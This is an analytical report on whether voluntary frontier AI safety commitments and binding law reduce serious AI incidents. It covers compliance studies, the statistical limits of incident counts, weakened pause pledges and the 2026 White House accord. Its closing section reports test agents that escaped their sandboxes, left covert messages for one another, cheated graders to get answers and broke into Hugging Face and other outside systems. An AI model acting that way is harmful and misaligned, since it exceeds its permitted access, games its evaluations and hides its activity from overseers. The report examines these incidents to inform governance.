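# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and the rate of serious incidents

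## What the question asks and how an effect on incidents would show

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI systems about how they will test, secure and release those systems. In the best-known early set, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies signed later, and a further set of promises followed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

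The question is whether voluntary frontier AI safety commitments lower the rate of serious incidents, and whether binding law lowers it more. Both parts are about cause and effect, so answering them requires knowing what the same companies would have done if they had made no commitments, or if no statute had applied to them. Lists of signatories and incidents don't contain that information.

### The terms

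A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and coding agents) at or near the current highest level of capability. That level keeps changing, so lawmakers define it with numerical thresholds. California's *SB 53* (2025), a statute on catastrophic risks from AI, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

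A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as such. It is one of several soft instruments, including codes, principles and pledges, that set expectations for companies without legal force. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant also counts private standards, professional guidelines and certification programmes as soft instruments, and he considers their main weakness to be that no government can directly enforce them. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks are also soft instruments unless a statute backs them.

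A binding contract is a private agreement that its parties can enforce in court or by arbitration, without a statute. Companies enter contracts as freely as they make voluntary commitments, and the two differ only after a breach, when the other party to a contract can seek enforcement. Binding law is a statute or regulation that applies whether or not a company agreed to it, and a breach can bring a penalty or an order. These categories can overlap. For example, California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face civil penalties, which gives legal force to what began as company policy.

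A serious incident is an event that causes death, serious injury, grave rights abuse or major damage, or in which an AI system breaks into outside systems or escapes its developer's control. Official definitions are mostly narrower. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to actual harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm and include near misses. It classes an AI incident as serious only if it has led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

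Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) leaves its test environment and copies files from another company's server, and nobody is hurt. Under the broad definition, this is a serious incident. Under the OECD definition, it is probably an incident, but a serious one only if the damage to the other company is serious. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. The event could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Three people each using a different one of these definitions could therefore report different totals for the same year.

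### Signing, complying, reducing hazards, reducing incidents

People who say that a safety promise "works" may mean that companies signed it, that they did what it says, that dangerous conditions became rarer, or that serious incidents became rarer. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next, and most of the available evidence on AI concerns the first two.

The gap between signing and complying is the easiest to see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average company scored 53%. The score measures only documented compliance, so a company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero on that indicator. A perfect score would show that a company tests its models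 and reports on them, but not whether this makes anyone safer.

Compliance can also be perfect because the rule requires nothing new. Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar, defines compliance in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces desired changes in behaviour. In his clearest example, the international whaling treaties for most of their history set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. The whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues more generally that a high rate of compliance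 with treaties often reflects what the states chose to require of themselves. Conversely, a demanding standard that half the companies miss may change their conduct more than an easy one that all of them meet.

Binding laws, like voluntary commitments, can require what some companies already do. In the findings that open its act, California noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and gave inconsistent reporting by some companies as the reason for a mandate. A developer that already had a good framework could comply with that part of the law without changing what it did. Any effect would come from lagging companies improving their practices, from the threat of penalties for companies tempted to drop a practice later, and from duties that no company had taken on voluntarily.

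A commitment can change a company's conduct without reducing hazards. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the US chemical industry's code, King and Lenox (2000) point out that the code set standards for inputs, such as programmes and staff, but none for outputs. A company could satisfy a clause on "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Likewise, an AI developer can run every promised test on a model and release it with its weaknesses unchanged.

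In March 2005 an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's injury rates had been improving, and according to the investigating panel's statement, reported by CBS News, the company mistook them for a sign that its process safety (the control of explosive and toxic materials) was acceptable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) also says that injury rates hindered BP's perception of process risk. Slips and falls are far more common than refinery explosions, and the precautions against the two have little in common. Similarly, a fall in offensive chatbot answers would reveal almost nothing about the chance that an agent breaks into a hospital's network.

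A period without serious incidents is also poor evidence that safety has improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) wrote that the passing of time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and may breed complacency. Even with no improvement, a developer that averages one serious incident every two years has a 37% chance of having none in any given two-year period.

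### How a promise could change conduct, and why it might not

A promise without penalties may have no effect, and economists have often predicted that it won't. The first reason to expect an effect is reputation. After a disaster, the public tends to blame the whole industry, so each company has a stake in how careful its competitors are. Jennifer Nash observes that the environmental codes of US trade associations arose in industries that citizens and governments distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

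King and Lenox describe three ways a code without formal sanctions could still work. Members can put pressure on one another, since it is embarrassing for a chief executive to hear in a closed meeting that his company is furthest behind. Norms can take hold inside a company and change what its managers regard as normal practice. Companies can also copy methods from one another, but this depends on the safer method also benefiting the company that adopts it, which matters a good deal for AI. A better tool for spotting misuse may spread this way, but a three-month delay before a release probably will not.

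Industries also regulate themselves in the hope of avoiding legislation. King argues in the Tuck School of Business essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on the threat of government regulation or the coercive power of outside groups, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. If he is right, voluntary commitments and law are not fully separate alternatives, because part of a commitment's effect may come from the threat of legislation. The commitment would then probably weaken when that threat recedes.

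Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. This freedom has some value because nobody yet knows which safety tests are good.

Free-riding works against all this. Suppose an extra round of testing costs a developer $100 million in delay and lowers the expected damage to the industry's reputation by $300 million, spread evenly over ten companies. The industry as a whole gains $200 million, but the developer that does the testing gets only $30 million of the benefit and so loses $70 million. Its competitors get the other $270 million, and perhaps some of its customers if they release first. A company that considered only its own finances would sign the commitment and skip the test. King and Lenox, citing the economist Mancur Olson, explain that small groups have less trouble with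 free-riding because one or two members are more likely to care enough about the common good to pay more than their share. Ten AI developers are a small group, but it is uncertain whether one of them would keep paying for tests while the others raced ahead.

A company may also join because it is careless. If nobody checks or expels members, poor performers gain the most from being known as members, which economists call adverse selection. After joining, any member can appear to follow the code without doing the work it requires (moral hazard). King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen" behind which good and bad companies look alike, and they add that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors may agree to impose on each other.

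Vague wording makes it even easier for companies to shirk. One of the White House promises, for example, is "empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Outsiders who believe it may then relax pressure that was helping.

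### Rates, comparisons and self-selection

An incident count means little unless it is divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have gone wrong. The result is an incident rate, such as accidents per plant-year, injuries per million hours worked, or break-ins per million runs of an AI agent. Measuring the effect of a promise or law also requires the counterfactual, the rate the same companies would have had without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from other companies or from earlier years. The estimate can be badly wrong because companies choose whether to sign.

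Take ten imaginary developers, five of which sign a safety promise.

| | Incidents before | Runs before | Rate before (per million) | Incidents after | Runs after | Rate after (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five signers | 8 | 4 million | 2.0 | 12 | 8 million | 1.5 |
| Five non-signers | 8 | 2 million | 4.0 | 12 | 4 million | 3.0 |

The estimated effect of the promise is zero. The incident rate fell by a quarter in both groups over the period, so the best guess is that the signers' rate would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 anyway. After the promise, signers had half the incident rate of non-signers, but this doesn't show that the promise worked, because the gap was just as large before they signed. It reflects self-selection, meaning that members differed from non-members beforehand. The number of incidents among signers rose by half, but this doesn't show that the promise failed,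 because their incident rate fell.

That guess assumes the two groups would have followed the same trend without the promise. If non-signers copy the signers' methods, the promise helps both groups and the comparison hides the benefit. If the signers were already planning to spend more on safety, the comparison overstates the promise's effect. Real data on AI developers give some reason to worry about the second possibility. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tended to score higher on documented compliance. Joining may have made these companies more diligent, or companies that were already diligent, or merely had more staff to write things up, may have joined early.

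Binding law removes much of the self-selection because companies don't choose whether to join, but it often also removes the comparison group. If a statute covers every large developer, researchers have to compare those developers with smaller companies, companies elsewhere, or their own records from before the law. None of these is a close match when a handful of developers sell the same models worldwide.

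### When better reporting looks like more harm

Incident statistics include only the incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. A serious safety regime usually improves both detection and disclosure, so the recorded count can rise even as the true number of incidents falls. Suppose an industry has 20 serious incidents in a year and 30% of them come to light, so the public record holds 6. It then adopts a regime that reduces true incidents to 12. The same regime requires companies to look for incidents and report them, which raises the share that comes to light to 80%. The record now holds 9.6 incidents, 60% more than before, although the true number has fallen by 40%.

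In this example, the record would show a fall only if the reported share stayed below 50%. The reporting effect therefore makes the regimes with the best disclosure look worse, and it can make those with the worst look better. If companies respond to a promise by keeping embarrassing events quiet, the record improves even though safety does not. The falsified Soviet whaling data are an extreme case of this. The reporting effect also biases any comparison between promises and law. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a law would probably increase the number of incidents on file even if it did exactly what its drafters hoped.

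Researchers in other fields often count events that are hard to hide, such as deaths. Frontier AI has no equally dependable measure yet. A break-in by an AI agent may leave no trace that the victim recognises, and the developer may be the only one able to find it in its logs.

### Ten companies are very few

Even with perfect reporting, equal exposure and no self-selection, chance would still make an effect hard to detect. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A group that averages 9 incidents a year will therefore quite often have 6 or 12.

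How many incidents does it take to detect a promise that halves the rate? The usual standard allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and demands an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Let *m* be the expected number of incidents in the comparison group, so that the signers expect *m*/2. Researchers commonly work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, whose variance is about 1/*m* + 2/*m*, or 3/*m*. The two thresholds correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the true difference is the logarithm of 2, about 0.693. This gives

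*m* ≈ 3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.693² ≈ 49.

To detect a halving of the incident rate, a study would need about 49 expected incidents in the comparison group and 25 among the signers. To detect a cut of a quarter, which would still be worth having, it would need about 221 and 166.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and the group at the frontier is no larger. If five of ten companies signed and each non-signer had one serious incident a year, the study would need about ten years of data. If each non-signer had one every two years, it would need about twenty. Comparing all ten companies with their own past instead would take about five years of data before the promise and five after, at one incident per company a year. Over such a span, the models, their uses and the number of users would have changed greatly.

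Even these figures are optimistic. Incidents cluster because one badly configured test environment can produce several, and clustered events provide less information than independent ones. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Perset and Aranda define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events", so a hundred intrusions by one swarm of agents could be one incident or a hundred. With totals this small, that choice alone could determine the result.

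For frontier AI, neither a finding of "no significant effect on serious incidents" nor a year without incidents after signing would show almost anything about whether voluntary commitments work. Near misses are more common and could provide an answer sooner, but only if companies record them by a common rule and they share causes with serious incidents. Public data will not soon be sufficient to measure an effect. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents from January 2027, but the data will be anonymised and aggregated, so the report alone will not allow anyone to calculate a single company's rate. The industries where researchers have had enough data to measure an effect have thousands of plants, mines or vehicles and decades of accident records.

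## What frontier AI companies promised and how far they kept it

Seven companies made the first White House promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 after launching its own AI product. All sixteen made the same eight promises. The table summarizes each one and shows how many yes-or-no indicators Wang and colleagues later divided it into.

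| Promise | Substance | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against thieves and insiders | 3 |
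| Vulnerability reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Provenance | Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and the protection of children, and empower trust and safety teams | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 3 |

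The promises covered a limited set of models. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. That wording excluded a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4. When the second group signed, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in developers behind the frontier. Either version could exclude a small, cheap model with millions of users. The companies also intended to keep the promises only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

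The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, and no one else had that job. Only the promise on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises formally stayed in place.

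### What the companies could document

Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside the companies whether they had kept their commitments. They took 30 indicators word for word from the commitments, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. They read the companies' own blog posts, research papers, product policies and model cards (fact sheets that developers publish with a model), and used the AI search service Perplexity to find anything they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They ended the search on 31 December 2024.

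The companies' scores varied widely around the average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores also varied widely between promises. Six of the eight promises had at least one company scoring 100%, and five had at least one scoring zero.

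Companies scored worst on model-weight security, averaging 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators and 16 companies. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. Weight security matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The zeros are hard to interpret, though, because a company may have good reason not to reveal its defences to potential attackers, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the silence. They also think the promise poorly suits signatories that mostly don't develop models. Meta, which was among the top six overall, let anyone download the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to guard than OpenAI did.

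The scores measure disclosure, not conduct or incidents, and they can't show that the promises changed anything. The automated search asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work finished months before signing could earn a company a point. The higher scores of early signatories may also partly reflect extra time, since the first seven companies had 17 months between signing and the cut-off, while Apple had five. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it without promising. Such reports would at least give researchers a starting point for estimating what would have happened without the promises.

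The study's data stop at the end of 2024, before the most capable models of 2026 existed and before several developers rewrote the policies it used as evidence. A company's score from then is therefore a poor guide to what it discloses today.

### The Seoul promise not to build

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, went further by committing each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy that model. The first signatories included Mistral of France, Zhipu of China (now Z.ai) and the large American developers, and others joined later.

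Unlike the eight White House promises, the Seoul promise could, in principle, require a company to give up a product. Its weakness is that the company sets the threshold, designs the tests, judges the safeguards and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. For biological weapons, for example, the company has to decide how much help is too much, and for whom. If the framework forbids "significant" help to a person without training, two honest evaluators could read the same test results differently, and managers who want to release the model will be tempted to choose the reading that allows it. A company can also raise its threshold shortly before a release and still comply with the wording of the promise.

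Whether a company published a framework is much easier to establish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, so at least four of the original 16 Seoul signatories did neither that year. A company that published in 2024 and did not update its framework in 2025 would be among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks and recently updated them. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed at Seoul, and the deadline for publishing a framework had passed more than a year before.

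The quality of the published frameworks varies. The institute's reviewers found that some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes. At xAI, they found no procedure that connected crossing a threshold with a decision about release, so a framework like xAI's fulfils the promise to publish but provides no way to carry out the promise not to deploy.

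### The companies step back

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its main finding on promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

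| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
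| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

The grades deserve some caution because each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's outlook, even if it tests its models well. The framework grades also mix the quality of a document with the reviewers' view of the company. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, had not published frameworks and got a D-, largely because of the regulatory environment in China. A C+ is also not evidence that a company has a lower incident rate than one with an F.

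The finding about pauses is much less subjective, because anyone can compare the old text of a framework with the new one. Anthropic's case is the clearest. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Inadequate safeguards would therefore require a pause only if Anthropic also had a significant lead, and Anthropic would judge both conditions. Several developers released comparable models within weeks of one another that year, so Anthropic may rarely have such a lead.

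Version 3.0 replaced the pledge as part of a complete rewrite, built around published plans for safety work (Frontier Safety Roadmaps) and published assessments (Risk Reports). The index credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, and the company kept the highest grade of the nine. The new policy is more informative, but its promise to stop is weaker, so outsiders may learn more about the risks of a model that Anthropic would previously have promised not to build.

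According to Semafor, Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development. There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on, and after some months they have the lead, the customers and most of the influence over what happens next. The world may be no safer as a result. OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let itself adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change.

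The argument works only if the company that keeps going is more careful than the others, and every company can believe this of itself. It also fails if every company adopts it. If four developers stay within three months of one another and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, none of them will have such a lead. All four will then continue with safeguards they consider inadequate, whereas the old pledge would have stopped any company that made it. This could happen even if each of them would prefer that all four stop.

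In mid-2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that these offers applied only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. No company committed to pausing first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The institute wants Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their earlier pause commitments. Its reviewers described the changes to those commitments as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally.

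Companies have withdrawn other promises besides pause pledges. According to the same index, several developers that had banned military uses of their models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Still, companies could narrow their promises on both pausing and military use whenever they chose, with no penalty beyond criticism.

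In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. This promise is much easier to verify than a conditional pause, because it only requires checking whether evaluators have a desk at the company and access to its models. The evaluators could also later report whether the company kept its other promises.

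### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, President Trump hosted the leading AI developers at the White House and published a one-page accord on Truth Social. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first companies to sign voluntary commitments in 2023, did not, and neither did any Chinese or European company.

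The signatories agreed to four layers of control, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
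- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

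The White House commitments of 2023 mostly listed things to do to a model, such as testing it, marking its output and publishing its limits, whereas the accord describes an organisation in which some people run the controls and others check on them. The third layer could matter most, and King's point about third-party checks gives some reason for hope about it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that developers have so far done much of their safety testing themselves.

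However, the accord leaves almost everything about the auditor to the company, which chooses and pays the auditor. According to the National Law Review, the text contains no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish the results. The accord also gives the board committee no instructions on what to do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

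The auditor also assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's control is a weekly review of a small sample of its agents' logs. If staff do the review every week, an auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if an agent had spent six days inside another company's network. The US chemical industry's code had the same gap between carrying out measures and achieving results.

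The accord also contains no promise comparable to the companies' 2023 commitment to publish the capabilities, limits and safety tests of their most powerful models. Outsiders may therefore have to take a company's word for the result of an audit.

No federal agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose while Congress was at an impasse. Part of the accord's effect may depend on the threat of legislation, which the opposition and impasse weaken but do not eliminate. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start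 and not the only thing they would ever do.

Outside commentators were split on the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Neither could cite results, because the companies had signed the accord only days before.

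### What outsiders can check, and when

The accord itself set no deadlines. They were agreed after the six companies met on 3 December 2026 with the White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The White House announced the dates in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement, the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls.

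| What the companies agreed to | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Only what the company announces |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and the scope of its work, if the company discloses them |
| Announce a process and timetable for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
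| Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee exists and has met, if the company discloses it |

Only the announcement of the process and timetable is public by nature. It should cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to count how many of the six companies have made this announcement and check whether it includes dates and tests or only intentions. A refusal to name the auditor would also be informative, since there is little commercial reason to keep the name secret.

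The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so for the first weeks an auditor may have nothing fixed to audit against. Early audits could still be useful if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be checking compliance with rules they had helped set. The board deadline is softer than the others, since the companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have a committee meet. It may still become one of the easier commitments to verify, because Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed companies that describe their board committees in yearly filings to shareholders. A new committee and its members should appear there in 2027.

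Older promises differ just as much in how easily outsiders can check them. At each major release, anyone can see whether a developer has published the model's limits and safety tests, as the 2023 signatories said they would. They can also look up whether a Seoul signatory has a framework and compare its versions. Outsiders mostly can't check promises about weight security and insider threats until a theft becomes known.

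The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is the hardest to check. If a company keeps it, the model never exists and the public may never hear of the decision. Outsiders could detect a breach only if they knew the true test results and the threshold that applied at the time, both of which the company controls. An evaluator working inside the company could report whether the promise was kept, but only if the contract allows publication. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines include a date by which anyone outside the companies will see an audit report.

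## The serious AI incidents of 2026 and what the promises did

The White House accord followed a summer in which AI agents from several of its signatories broke into other organisations' computers. In the best-documented cases, the companies were still testing or training the agents, and no customer was using them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and communicated with one another, though they were not supposed to do either.

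The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck got onto the internet through flaws in a shared software service and searched other companies' systems for answers. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the grader might also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

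From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind. The event counts as serious under a definition that includes breaking into outside systems, but probably not under the OECD's narrower definition.

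OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident because heavy agent activity had knocked out the shared service. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

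An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack, published a disclosure on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the activity to the attack on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July, two days after the alert and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour behind the attack.

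California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The sightings in May support the view that the escape from the sandbox was foreseeable. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face specifically, but OpenAI didn't need to know the target to stop the tests.

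### Other incidents

On 31 July, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) says the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. On 5 August, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken further unauthorised actions in security evaluations.

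Meta had a similar case. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five known cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and wrote that agents from all three left test environments and reached real organisations' systems. The article comes from a small trade site, so it is weaker evidence than a company's own report.

California's complaint against OpenAI covers much more than Hugging Face. IBTimes UK lists alleged incidents involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the attorney general's office also alleges unauthorised access to government databases that store sensitive health information. If agents read patients' records, that would be much closer to a serious violation of rights than anything known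 to have happened at Hugging Face. No court has tested these allegations.

| When | What happened and who was affected | When the company knew | When others learned of it | Closest existing promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests | By 30 July | 30 July | Testing for dangerous abilities |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Early signs in late May, alert on 19 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and OpenAI its role on 21 July | Testing for dangerous abilities |
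| July or August | Meta's agents left a test environment and reached an outside organisation | By 20 September | By 20 September | Testing for dangerous abilities |
| Before 16 November | OpenAI's agents allegedly accessed government health databases and other outside systems | Disputed in court | OpenAI notified some organisations privately, and California made its allegations on 16 November | Testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks |
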